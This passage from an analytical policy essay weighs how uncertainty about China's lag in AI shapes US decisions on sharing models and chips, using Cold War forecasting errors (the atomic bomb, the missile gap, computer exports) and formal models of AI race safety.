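None of these statements includes a figure for the loss. Another witness, Kyle Chan, said in written testimony for the same hearing that China's best models were behind by "several months or more". That is a fair summary of the tests, but it sets no upper limit, so a worried reader can assume almost any gap.

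The political scientist Chaim Kaufmann, who studied the American case for invading Iraq in 2003, counted claims as threat inflation if they went beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible, or if they formed a consistent pattern of worst-case claims across largely unrelated questions. By the first standard, an official who says that China might be only three months behind isn't inflating the threat, because that is within the range of estimates. The second standard is more useful for sharing decisions. To conclude that a transfer would close the lead, an official may have to assume that the rival is far behind, has enough chips to run the model widely, can improve the weights as fast as the leader does and wouldn't have caught up soon anyway. Each assumption may be plausible, but it is much less likely that all of them are true.

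Some of the worst cases also contradict each other. If the official fears that China has strong unreleased models and is really only a month behind, a transfer of weights can advance China by only about a month. If the official fears that a transfer would advance China by nine months, China must be at least nine months behind. Each fear is reasonable separately, but a government that adds them together counts a loss that can't occur.

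Planning for the worst case can favor either sharing or refusing, depending on whether the worst case means the shortest lead or the largest loss. Suppose the model is six months old and the recipient is equally likely to be three or nine months behind. Without the transfer, the lead is three or nine months. With it, the lead is three or six. A government that wants to guard against a very short lead has no reason to refuse, since the shortest possible lead is three months either way. A government that wants to avoid a large loss will refuse, because sharing could cut the lead from nine months to six. For a brand-new model, both rules favor refusing, because sharing it would bring the lead to zero whatever the lag was, unless the leader had something better in reserve.

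Refusing to share has a worst case too, in which a rival never hears about a dangerous flaw and releases a model with it. Rendall and colleagues argue more broadly that the dangers of a race include losing control of advanced AI, as well as being overtaken and triggering a war, and that the United States should put more effort into cooperation on safety. But they also acknowledge that a sudden acceleration in AI progress could give one state a decisive advantage. If that is likely, a lead of a few months could matter a great deal, and an official who refuses to risk it isn't being irrational.

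The US government hasn't always behaved as if the worst case were certain. In an interview on 14 May 2026, Bessent called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead. Reuters reported at the same time that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Bessent didn't know about the approvals and said they were a matter for the Commerce Department. The official who most fears the loss and the official who approves the sale may work in different departments, so it is hard to treat the government as a single planner preparing for the worst case.

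Opposition politicians have been less restrained about the sales. After the January decision to allow them, the Democratic congressman Gabe Amo asked "Why are we giving up our advantage?", according to Reuters' *Trump's greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*. He assumed that selling the chips meant losing the advantage, but the sales that had gone through by autumn probably shortened the US lead by no more than a month or two.

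### What a refusal can't teach

A government that refuses a transfer learns nothing directly about what the transfer would have done. As a result, estimates of the loss that start out right on average can become too high.

Suppose a certain kind of transfer would narrow the lead by three months, and the government will accept a loss of up to four. Its first estimate is equally likely to be one, three or five months, which is right on average. If the estimate is one or three, the government shares, observes the result and settles on three. If the estimate is five, it refuses and goes on believing five. The average belief rises from 3 months to about 3.7 because the government corrects its estimate only if it shares, and it doesn't share when the estimate is too high.

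This mechanism is real but probably weaker than the example suggests, because even after a government shares, it doesn't observe how much sharing narrowed the gap. If it sold chips to a rival and the rival then caught up, it could attribute the gain to the chips or to the rival's engineers.

A government that refuses to share still gets some evidence, because its rival keeps releasing models. With K3, released after almost four years of American chip controls, a Chinese company came within about five months of the frontier without an official transfer of American weights. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that much of the model's success came from the talent, infrastructure and resources behind it. If so, refusing to share protects less of the lead than its supporters hope.

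The White House drew a different lesson. Stan (2026) reported in *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* that an official said Moonshot had used banned chips and distilled American models. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. If the official was right, K3 showed how much transfers help a rival, and Washington should stop more of them. K3 could therefore strengthen either belief, depending on how people thought Moonshot had built it.

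Even if Moonshot did distil American models, K3 wouldn't show the effect of a full transfer of weights. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, a Council on Foreign Relations discussion, a speaker who wanted tighter controls said that distillation lets Chinese companies recover only part of the training process. A government that used leaks to estimate the loss from handing over a complete model would probably underestimate it, while one that treated every leak as the escape of a complete model would overestimate the loss from leaks.

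A government learns more from a small sale than from a refusal or a large sale, because it can see where the chips go and stop further sales. The first H200 shipments, for example, encountered a power shortage in Hong Kong.

### Kimi K3 and the opposite error

Governments can also be too relaxed about their lead. Until July 2026, American AI leaders and policymakers "took comfort" in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead*. After DeepSeek's breakthrough, White House technology adviser David Sacks had put the lead lower, at perhaps three to six months, according to Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*.

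In the May interview, Bessent attributed Beijing's interest in discussing guardrails to the American lead, and doubted that the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead. This could mean that the follower wants talks because it is behind, or that the leader can risk them because it is ahead. In either case, a belief about the size of the lead supports the cooperation, and finding out that the lead is smaller than believed could undermine it.

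Officials who overestimate their lead will overestimate the loss from some transfers and worry too little about others. Suppose they think the lead is twelve months when it is really five. They will overestimate the loss from sharing a brand-new model, because they expect to lose twelve months and would lose five. But they will be too relaxed about selling chips. One estimate is that H200 sales at the legal cap would narrow the lead by four months. Officials would expect to have eight months left after those sales, when they would have only one.

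Sellers have a reason to encourage this kind of comfort, since a licence is easier to get when the estimated loss is fewer months. Nvidia's denial about K3 may be correct, but Nvidia would have had reason to make it even if it were false. American model developers, who describe distillation as a grave loss, have the opposite interest. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation against Chinese companies outright and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to the summary in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, a translation by a Georgetown University research centre. An official who asks interested parties how much a transfer is worth will get answers that largely reflect their interests.

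The reaction to Kimi K3 shows how quickly the accepted estimate of the gap can change while the policy advice stays the same. On 17 July, the day after the announcement, Sacks called the model "concerning" and noted that a Chinese model had ranked first on a front-end coding test for the first time. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that Sacks concluded America was "tying itself in knots" with rules, including proposals for federal agencies to approve models before release. About a week later, after CAISI and AISI had published their results on hacking, Sacks wrote that the panic over Kimi had to stop. Sacks argued that American models were still ahead, and by more if one counted the laboratories' unreleased models. InternetUA's *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026) reported that Sacks again concluded that light regulation was working.

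Sacks's first post relied on a subject where K3 was unusually strong, and the second on one where it was weak. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the strongest American models completed 28.5. This is good evidence about hacking, but it doesn't settle how far behind K3 is at writing software or doing research. Both recommendations came before the measurement. The first post understated the lead, and the second may have been closer to the truth.

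Others in Washington responded differently to the news. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, cited the same CAISI report as evidence of an American lead. By 27 July the White House and Congress were considering proposals to ban or restrict open-weight models like K3, according to a *Washington Examiner* opinion piece, *China blows past America on AI* (2026). Lobbyists were pressing the administration to treat such models as a security threat, TechCentral.ie reported in *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026). Chow found Washington debating transfers, specifically how tightly to control access to the best American models, but most of the rest of the debate was about domestic regulation and which models American companies should be allowed to use.

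The alarm faded as American companies released new models. K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index in July. By mid-September it was ninth, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). This drop is weak evidence about the lag, because one company's models can take several places above a rival in a single month. Samm Sacks, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, still described the gap as "narrow and fragile".

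The talks continued after K3. At the White House in September, Trump and Xi agreed on a system for alerting each other to AI incidents, though Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he feared losing the American lead (ChinaTechNews, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In November Bessent said the two governments also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Neither measure gives China a model or a chip, so an American official could agree to both without first deciding whether the lead was three months or nine.

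## Past estimates of a rival's technological lag

Historians can check the estimates American officials made of their rivals' technology during the Cold War, whereas most estimates of China's lag in AI can't be checked yet. Three cases are useful because the government had to judge how far a rival lagged, or was thought to lead, while deciding what to share, sell or build. Officials overestimated the rival's abilities in some cases and underestimated them in others.

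### The atomic bomb, 1945 to 1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. That September, in his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), Henry Stimson told Truman that the Soviet Union would need between four and twenty years to learn how to make one. His deputy, Robert Patterson, wrote in the *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* that this wide range came from the scientists, industrialists and Army officers who had built the bomb. They had no doubt that the Soviet Union could succeed without American help.

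The table lists some of the estimates with the dates they implied. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, a little over four years after the first American test.

| Who estimated, and when | Time needed | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Stimson's advisers, September 1945 | 4 to 20 years | 1949 to 1965 |
| General Leslie Groves, September 1945 | About 10 years | 1955 |
| Leo Szilard, physicist, October 1945 | 6 years | 1951 |
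| Groves, November 1945 | 15 to 20 years | 1960 to 1965 |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg, December 1945 | Perhaps 2 years | 1947 |
| Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe, physicists, 1946 | 5 years | 1951 |
| CIA, July 1948 | Probably 5 years | 1953 |

Nearly everyone overestimated how long the Soviet Union would take to build an atomic bomb. Groves, who had run the American bomb project and knew more about it than anyone, gave the longest estimate. The historian Michael Gordin (*How Long Until Armageddon?*) found that people with more secret information tended to give longer estimates. Groves knew that the Americans and British controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, and he knew how much industry the project had needed.

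Groves had asked American industrialists what Soviet factories could do. *(W)Archives* (Houghton, 2014) quotes a DuPont official as saying that the Soviets would not "live long enough" to build a plutonium plant like the American one, even with the blueprints. DuPont's president thought they would need at least four or five years if they already had the basic plans. His estimate was close to the truth. Houghton blames Groves's error on the assumption that the Soviets would do everything the American way. Gordin adds that Groves judged the Soviet economy by how it would work in normal circumstances, but Stalin could put the bomb ahead of everything else his ruined country needed.

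#### How the CIA got more precise and less accurate

In October 1946 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 it considered mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible. It repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, attributes the error mainly to analysts who trusted prewar geological surveys showing little good uranium ore in Soviet territory over better evidence.

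The best of that evidence came from a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. In early 1947 a source there reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, while the United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. The only plausible use for calcium that pure was making uranium metal, and the shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons of it a month. The analysts concluded that the known ore could not support a programme that big, so it must be going badly.

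In June 1947, analysts worked out a worst case by assuming that the Soviets had just reached the point the Americans had reached in December 1942, when their first reactor started. The Americans had then needed 31 months to test a bomb, so the analysts called January 1950 the "absolute lower limit" for a Soviet test. The Soviets tested a bomb four months before that. The method was good, but the analysts' starting point was six months too late, because the first Soviet reactor had started in December 1946. Thirty-one months from then is July 1949, one month before the test.

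#### What sharing would have cost

Stimson wanted the United States, backed by Britain, to offer the Soviet Union a direct agreement under which all three would stop making and improving bombs, the Americans would impound those they had, and the three would share civilian uses of atomic energy, but not the bomb itself. He admitted that the Soviets might then get into production "a little sooner". But he thought the exact date mattered far less than whether they were willing partners when they got there, and that negotiating with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip" would only make them work harder. That argument holds whether the lag is four years or twenty.

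When the cabinet discussed the plan on 21 September, six people agreed with Stimson outright, three opposed him and others wanted to wait, according to the minutes in the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945). Truman pointed out that they were discussing only scientific knowledge, not industrial methods. Fred Vinson, the treasury secretary, asked whether America would "give everything and receive nothing", and recalled that the country had scrapped much of its navy before Pearl Harbor. The minutes record no estimate of how much time the Soviets would save.

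The secretary of state, James Byrnes, disliked the idea of sharing for another reason. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945) for 23 October record Patterson's report that the scientists agreed the secret could be kept for only five to fifteen years. Byrnes replied that cooperation depended on free inspection, and that American representatives could hardly get around Romania and Bulgaria, let alone the Soviet Union. Two weeks earlier he had said his views were closest to those of Groves. Fear of a shorter lead was only part of the case against sharing, and better estimates would not have resolved Byrnes's objection about inspection.

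In March 1946, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed an international authority that would own the dangerous parts of the atomic industry. The United States would disclose what it knew in stages. A group of consultants chaired by David Lilienthal wrote the report, which is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report. In its covering letter, a committee led by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and including Groves, estimated how much time the first stage of disclosure would save another country. A country able to build a bomb in five years might save "as much as a year", but the disclosure would make no appreciable difference to one that needed much longer.

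Groves wrote in 1948 that the Soviets would need a decade even with complete blueprints. He was estimating how much disclosure would narrow the lead separately from the size of the lead, which most officials do not do for AI. Anyone who shared his belief in a twenty-year lag should have been the least worried about disclosing theory, because Soviet progress would be limited by factories rather than by knowledge of physics.

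The consultants were more cautious than the covering letter. In the last part of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* they wrote that no reliable estimate was possible. Disclosure might save a rival no significant time, or it might save "a year or so", depending on the rival's plans and on what it already knew. They did not know how much the Soviets already knew, which was a great deal.

#### What the spies added

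Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb followed that design. David Holloway, the leading historian of the Soviet project, believes that stolen secrets saved the Soviets months or even years. According to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), the best estimates are that the Soviets could have built a bomb without the secrets by 1951 or 1952, which would put the saving between one and a half and three years.

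Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, thinks the time the Soviets saved by spying is very hard to quantify, because their scientists didn't fully trust the stolen information and redid the work. Most of the work was also in making the plutonium and uranium, where the spies helped less. Holloway said in *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that uranium was a huge worry for the Soviets, who in August 1945 didn't know where they would get it. They found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and their chief scientist estimated that this alone saved a year on the first reactor. Holloway also noted that the first Soviet test, which shocked Washington, came well behind Moscow's schedule, which originally called for a bomb in 1947.

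The American government overestimated its lead, and probably also how much it would lose by official disclosure. The theoretical facts on offer in 1946 would have saved a country that lacked them at most a year, and the Soviets had much of the same information, or better, from Fuchs. American officials couldn't have allowed for this because their security services hadn't caught any spies at Los Alamos. The United States took a modified version of the report's plan to the United Nations in June 1946, but the two sides never agreed on it, and the United States shared nothing with Moscow. Bad estimates don't fully explain the refusal, and Holloway doubts that any offer would have stopped Stalin from wanting his own bomb.

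### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

Eight years after the first Soviet atomic test, Washington made the opposite mistake and overestimated the Soviet Union. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States in about half an hour, and in October it used the same kind of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about missiles for the next few years, saying in November 1959 that a single factory had produced 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a year. Many Americans came to believe that their country would soon face a "missile gap", with the Soviet Union far ahead.

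An American intelligence estimate projected 35 Soviet ICBMs on launchers in mid-1960 and 140 to 200 in mid-1961, and the Air Force expected several hundred soon after that. By the summer of 1961, the agencies' figures for Soviet launchers ranged from "a few" to 125, according to a September 1961 memorandum published by the State Department. The memorandum also said that the official estimate of 50 to 100 was probably too high. The real number was about four, not counting the test range, so the official estimate was at least twelve times too high.

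Analysts had seen successful tests and knew that Soviet industry could build a large number of missiles, but they had not seen them. They estimated what the Soviets could produce and assumed that they would produce it. The first Soviet ICBM was huge and slow to prepare for launch, and Moscow built only a handful while it waited for a better one. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) accepts that the estimates of 1957 to 1960 contributed to the scare but denies that they caused it. It blames the impression that the Soviet surge in missiles and spaceflight made on analysts, politicians and the public. That conclusion is convenient for the CIA, though Soviet boasts and Sputnik would surely have alarmed people without any secret estimates.

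The agencies' estimates also matched their interests. The Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles, gave high figures, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave low ones. Gordin found the same split over the Soviet bomb in the 1940s, when the Air Force expected it soon, the Navy expected it late, and each could find data to support its view.

Satellite photographs ended the argument over the size of the Soviet missile force. U-2 spy planes had covered only part of the Soviet Union, and President Eisenhower stopped the flights after the Soviets shot one down on 1 May 1960. A few months later, as Gresham recounts for the Warfare History Network, the first Corona satellites took over. A satellite could photograph more territory in a day than the U-2s had covered in four years. Analysts could check the places where they had suspected launch sites, and most had none.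 The revised *National Intelligence Estimate*, published by the State Department, noted that Soviet propaganda had "assiduously cultivated an image of great ICBM strength", while most of the Soviet ability to strike the United States lay in bombers and submarines. It lowered the estimate of ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25, which was still several times too high.

John F. Kennedy had already campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and in the spring of 1961 his administration had asked Congress for money to speed up its missile submarines and the Minuteman, a new ICBM. It did not reverse course when the gap turned out not to exist, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen. The Air Force had wanted even more, so fear of a gap is only one explanation for the size of the force.

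The missile gap didn't involve a decision about sharing technology, so it can't show whether governments overestimate what they lose by sharing. It does show that a government can underestimate its own lead so badly that it believes it is behind. That mistake could affect a sharing decision in either direction. In theory, a government that wrongly thinks it is behind should see little to lose by sharing, but it is unlikely to want to help its rival.

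### Computers for the Soviet bloc

The United States was ahead in computers, and from the early 1970s it sold them to the Soviet Union and its allies. The questions were how powerful a computer it could safely sell and whether sales were the main danger.

In 1976, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, produced the influential Bucy report, named after its chairman, Texas Instruments executive J. Fred Bucy. The task force argued that export controls should protect American lead time, mainly by holding back design and manufacturing know-how. A buyer who gets a complete factory, with engineers to train its staff, can go on making better computers, which a buyer who gets only a finished computer cannot do. Similarly, a rival that can keep improving a transferred AI model gains more than one that can only use it.

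The next year the Carter administration refused to let the American company Control Data sell a Cyber 76 to the Soviet weather service. The machine was a version of the CDC 7600, the world's fastest computer when it appeared in 1969. Opponents of the sale feared that the Soviets would use it for military calculations, such as weapons design. Their fear had some basis, since the standard Soviet scientific computer, the BESM-6, performed about a million operations a second, and the American machine was at least ten times faster. The Soviet Union did not have a comparable machine of its own until the Elbrus-2 in the mid-1980s.

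On those dates the Soviet lag in the fastest computers was about fifteen years, and the Cyber 76 would have given one Soviet institute a machine about eight years early. By Bucy's reasoning, Soviet engineers would have learned little from it about how to make another. The gap between the two countries' best computers would have narrowed by years, but the gap between their computer industries would hardly have changed. An official who looked only at the first gap would have overestimated the damage, unless the machine went to a weapons laboratory, where it might have mattered a good deal.

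In the late 1960s the Soviet bloc decided to build a common family of computers, the Unified System, by copying the design of IBM's System/360 so that they could run IBM's software. IBM had announced the 360 in 1964, and the first copies appeared in 1972. IBM announced the 370 in 1970, and the bloc's equivalents reached users in the late 1970s. The lag was roughly eight years for both generations.

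Critics of the policy, including some Soviet computer designers, argued that copying was bound to leave the bloc behind. A copyist can't start until the original is on sale and then has to work out how to manufacture it with poorer components, and by then the leader has moved on. Copying also took engineers and money away from original Soviet designs, some of which had been quite good. The critics' argument is plausible but unproven, because nobody knows how far behind the bloc would have been if it had gone its own way. IBM's software saved it an enormous amount of programming, so copying may have kept the gap from growing even though it didn't close it.

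Published estimates of the Soviet lag usually ranged from about five years to more than ten, and differed by component. In 1985 the US intelligence agencies reported that the Western lead in microelectronics had fallen from ten years or more in the mid-1970s to four to six, largely because of Soviet purchases and theft. That estimate now seems to understate how far behind the Soviet industry was. When the Soviet market opened around 1990, its computer makers couldn't compete with imported machines, and most of them soon gave up their own designs. The agencies may have been right about the best Soviet chips, but a country can make good samples of a chip long before it can make millions of reliable ones.

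### What three cases can support

Officials overestimated their lead in the case of the bomb and underestimated it in the case of the missile gap. Their estimates of the lag in computers were about right in general, but the 1985 figure probably understated it. The three errors therefore don't all fall on the same side. Even if they had, it would have proved little, because that would happen by chance one time in four if officials were equally likely to err in either direction.

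There is even less evidence that uncertainty makes governments overestimate the loss from sharing, because testing that claim requires estimates of how much sharing would narrow the gap. The atomic bomb is the only case with an official estimate of this kind that can be compared with later evidence. A committee that included Groves gave a modest figure of at most a year, which was probably still too high because Soviet spies had already obtained some of the information. The refusal to sell the Cyber 76 may have rested on an exaggerated estimate of the loss, but this can't be checked because the sale never took place.

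All three cases also involve the same two countries, and historians remember two of them because the estimates failed so badly. Accurate forecasts attract less attention. Gordin points out that American officials announced China's first nuclear test a few weeks before it happened in 1964. A fair sample would include that forecast and many unremarkable ones, and might show much smaller errors.

Some of the causes of these errors seem likely to recur. In 1947 analysts gave more weight to uranium ore, which they thought they could measure, than to a strange shipment of calcium. An analyst who trusts an official count of Chinese chips could make the same mistake by discounting a good model trained on smuggled or rented ones. The missile analysts treated what a rival could build as what it had built, and anyone estimating China's unreleased models risks doing the same. Gordin noticed that forecasters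 in the 1940s used "five years" for different milestones: the physics, a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile. They also kept repeating the number while the starting date moved. Catching up in AI lacks even a milestone as recognizable as a bomb test.

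## What models of races say about revealing capabilities

Governments make worse decisions when they misjudge a rival's technology, but formal models of technology races only partly support the idea that showing both sides the true gap helps. In most of them, rivals race less if they learn they are far apart but cut corners on safety if they learn they are close. The models that cover sharing assume that both sides already know the initial gap.

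### Safety against speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gives up some of its capability for safety, and the team with the most capability left wins. The winner's level of safety is the chance that its AI avoids a disaster, which would harm every team. In the model, the risk of disaster is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, higher when they know only their own, and highest when they know everyone's.

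In that model, the best performer always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. A state's capability x is a random number between 0 and μ, its safety s is between 0 and 1, and its performance is x − s. A state that wins safely gets 1, and a disaster is worth 0 to both. If the rival wins safely, the state gets 1 − η, where η is enmity, the share of the prize a state loses when its rival wins. At η = 1, a state values a disaster and its rival's safe win equally.

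The chance of winning depends on the difference in performance, d:

chance of winning = 1/(1 + e^(−m × d))

The number m is the race's decisiveness, or how reliably the better performer wins. A performer with a lead of 0.5 wins 62 per cent of the time at m = 1 and 95 per cent at m = 6.

### What rivals do once they know the gap

The effect of knowing the gap is easiest to see when m is so large that the better performer always wins. Two conditions then determine how safe each state is. First, the laggard gives up just enough safety to draw level with the leader, so the difference between their safety levels equals the gap in capability. Second, the laggard must have nothing to gain by cutting a little more and taking the win. Winning would be worth its own safety level to the laggard, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − η) times the leader's, so the two must be equal. Together the conditions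 give

leader's safety = gap ÷ η, up to a maximum of 1

When enmity between rivals (η) is 0.9, a capability gap of 0.09 gives a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90 per cent chance of disaster, while a gap of 0.9 gives full safety. Disclosure can therefore do great good or great harm, depending on the size of the gap it reveals. Lower enmity helps close rivals a good deal, since reducing η to 0.3 raises the safety level at a gap of 0.09 from 0.1 to 0.3.

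Nobody knows which effect to expect before the capabilities are revealed, so the comparison should use the average risk over all the capabilities the two states might have. The table shows this average, calculated from the model's formulas with η = 0.9 and the better performer always winning.

| Range of possible capabilities | States know neither capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
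|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 0 to 3 | 0% | 13% | 27% |

With the wider range of capabilities, disclosure doubles the risk. If each state knows only its own capability, races are dangerous when both states are weak, since a strong state feels safe enough to be careful. If both capabilities are public, races are dangerous when the states are closely matched, whether they are weak or strong. As the range widens, races between two weak states become rare faster than races between two closely matched states.

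Whether public information about capabilities makes a race riskier depends on how much luck affects the outcome. Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted the risk for η = 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, and found public information riskier than private information only when m was above about 6. Below that, where luck matters more, it was safer. If the better performer often loses anyway, a small cut in safety gains a state little, and two states that know they are close quickly stop making such cuts. States that can't see each other's capabilities adjust more slowly.

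Knowing neither capability is never riskier than knowing only one's own, but governments cannot choose it because they already know what their own laboratories have built. The choice is therefore between the second and third columns, and the better option depends largely on m. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, as most new AI models are. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, argue that m is low for the most important race, the one to transformative AI (AI that changes the whole strategic situation), because nobody knows what steps would lead there. Their argument is more convincing while those steps are unknown, and would weaken if both governments came to believe that one more large training run would decide the race.

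The historical evidence is thin. Emery-Xu and colleagues count the missile gap as a case where secrecy made a distant rival look dangerous, and the space race as a case where openness made close rivals hurry. After Sputnik, the United States rushed its own satellite programme, with a failed launch in December 1957 and a successful one the next month. They also quote Albert Einstein, who said in 1947 that if he had known Germany would fail to build an atomic bomb, "I would have done nothing for the bomb." These cases were chosen to illustrate the two effects, and Sputnik damaged American prestige as well as revealing Soviet capability.

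Models differ on whether a wide gap is safe. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, in an earlier model by Stafford, Trager and Allan Dafoe, where the race unfolds over time, a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. Enmity between Washington and Beijing is probably closer to high than to low.

### How people behave when they fall behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people recruited online as rival companies in a race and analysed the choices of 338 players. In each round, players chose either Safe development, which moved their company 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps and earned more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine. The player in front at the end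 won 100 points. Winners who had always chosen Unsafe faced a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of losing everything, depending on the group, and the risk was proportionally lower for winners who had chosen it less often.

Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions failed. Players were no more careful at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The findings about race position come from analyses they chose afterwards. When two players were level, a player who had just played Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. When both had just played Safe, each step behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third.

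The second result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It is barely significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.048), and not significant (p = 0.113) when the analysis leaves out each player's first choice. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, being ahead was instead estimated to make Unsafe somewhat more likely. The evidence that players feared a reckless rival is stronger than the evidence that they feared falling behind.

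Players could always see their rival's position and last move, so the experiment can't show whether revealing the gap makes people more careful. Hiding the gap from half the pairs would test that. An unsafe winner could lose its own money but couldn't hurt its rival. Two players who both chose Unsafe also earned twice as much per round as two who both chose Safe. Players might have been more cautious if they had risked a shared disaster.

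### Progress a rival cannot see

Two rivals that agree to slow down each need to know whether the other is keeping to the agreement, which is harder to see than a gap in test scores. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this problem for two firms. Each chooses a development speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, less than 1. There is no danger as long as the best model is no more capable than safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster can strike at any time and end both firms' profits. Mutual restraint means both firms advance at speed g.

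A firm's new capability becomes visible to its rival only when the firm deploys it, after a fixed delay. A firm that races in secret therefore gets ahead by

hidden lead = delay × (1 − g)

If g is 0.5 and the delay is four months, roughly the time between OpenAI announcing o3 and releasing it, the racer gains a lead worth two months of full-speed work. The rival can then race too, but it won't close that lead.

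Whether the hidden lead destroys cooperation depends on how dangerous racing is. If the danger is low, restraint fails however short the delay, because each firm would rather race even if its rival did the same. If the danger is high, restraint can last however long the delay, because advancing at a safe speed is the better choice even when the rival races. At intermediate danger, restraint holds only if the delay is below a threshold. Each firm keeps to speed g as long as it sees the other doing so, and races forever once it sees that the other hasn't. The threat of a permanent race deters cheating only if the cheater can't gain too much before the other firm notices.

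The threshold is very sensitive to the rate of disasters. With the profit figures from one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, and a constant chance of disaster beyond the safe level, the intermediate range runs from 0.5 to 1 disasters per unit of time. Raising the rate from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the longest tolerable delay about seven times as long. Nobody knows the real rate that precisely, so the model can't predict how many weeks of secrecy an agreement between laboratories could survive.

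Openness makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Even with the shortest delay, it is still an equilibrium for both firms to race, since neither would gain by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside the firms, as METR has done, could in effect shorten the delay.

Their players are firms, though they think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. The result on hidden progress assumes that the two firms start level, which those two countries don't. When the firms are unequal in the main version of the model, the cooperative strategy is for the follower to race until it catches up, while the leader waits if waiting is worthwhile. A firm that cares only about profit may accept this, because it avoids a disaster and still earns well when the two are tied. A government that fears what a rival might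 do with equal capability would find this much harder to accept, since it would lose its whole lead by cooperating.

### When a leader gains by sharing

In most race models, helping the laggard is dangerous even if the leader doesn't mind losing ground. With η = 0.9 and a decisive race, a transfer that narrows the gap from 0.9 to 0.45 cuts the leader's safety from 1 to 0.5. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) found something similar when they modelled subsidies for computing power in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. If better performance makes safety much harder to achieve, subsidies that narrow the gap encourage both sides to cut corners. Otherwise, helping the weaker side does little harm.

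Stafford and Trager designed a bargain that avoids this problem. The laggard gives up its own research towards transformative AI, and the leader shares an older discovery each time it makes a new one. The gap stays constant, the leader is sure to develop transformative AI first, and there are fewer accidents because only one side is experimenting. If either side cheats, both go back to racing.

In the main example, each discovery earns the leader 0.9 a period if it keeps the knowledge exclusive and 0.45 if it shares, so sharing lowers its payoff by 0.45 a period. In return, the leader avoids expected accident losses of 0.25 a period from the laggard's research. It also removes the chance that the laggard wins, which would turn the leader's gain of 1 a period into a loss of 4. Removing that chance is worth the lower payoff only if the laggard is close, but the laggard accepts only if it is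 too far behind to have a good chance of winning.

| Gap in discoveries | Laggard | Leader | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prefers to race | Would share | Race |
| 2 | Accepts the deal | Would share | Sharing |
| 3 or more | Accepts the deal | Prefers to keep everything | Race |

Raising the stakes can help by giving the leader more reason to share. When Stafford and Trager cut the loser's cost from 4 to 1, the laggard accepted a deal at any gap, but the leader no longer had enough reason to share. If the everyday benefits of AI are small, a wide gap is enough to prevent a race, because a distant laggard gives up or accepts a deal.

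Suppose the true gap is 2, but the leader thinks it is 3. The leader refuses a deal that would have benefited both sides, because it believes it will win without one. If instead the laggard thinks the gap is 1, it refuses because it believes it can catch up. In either case, a trustworthy measurement would lead both sides to accept the deal. But if both sides believe the gap is 2, a measurement showing that it is 1 or 3 would end the agreement.

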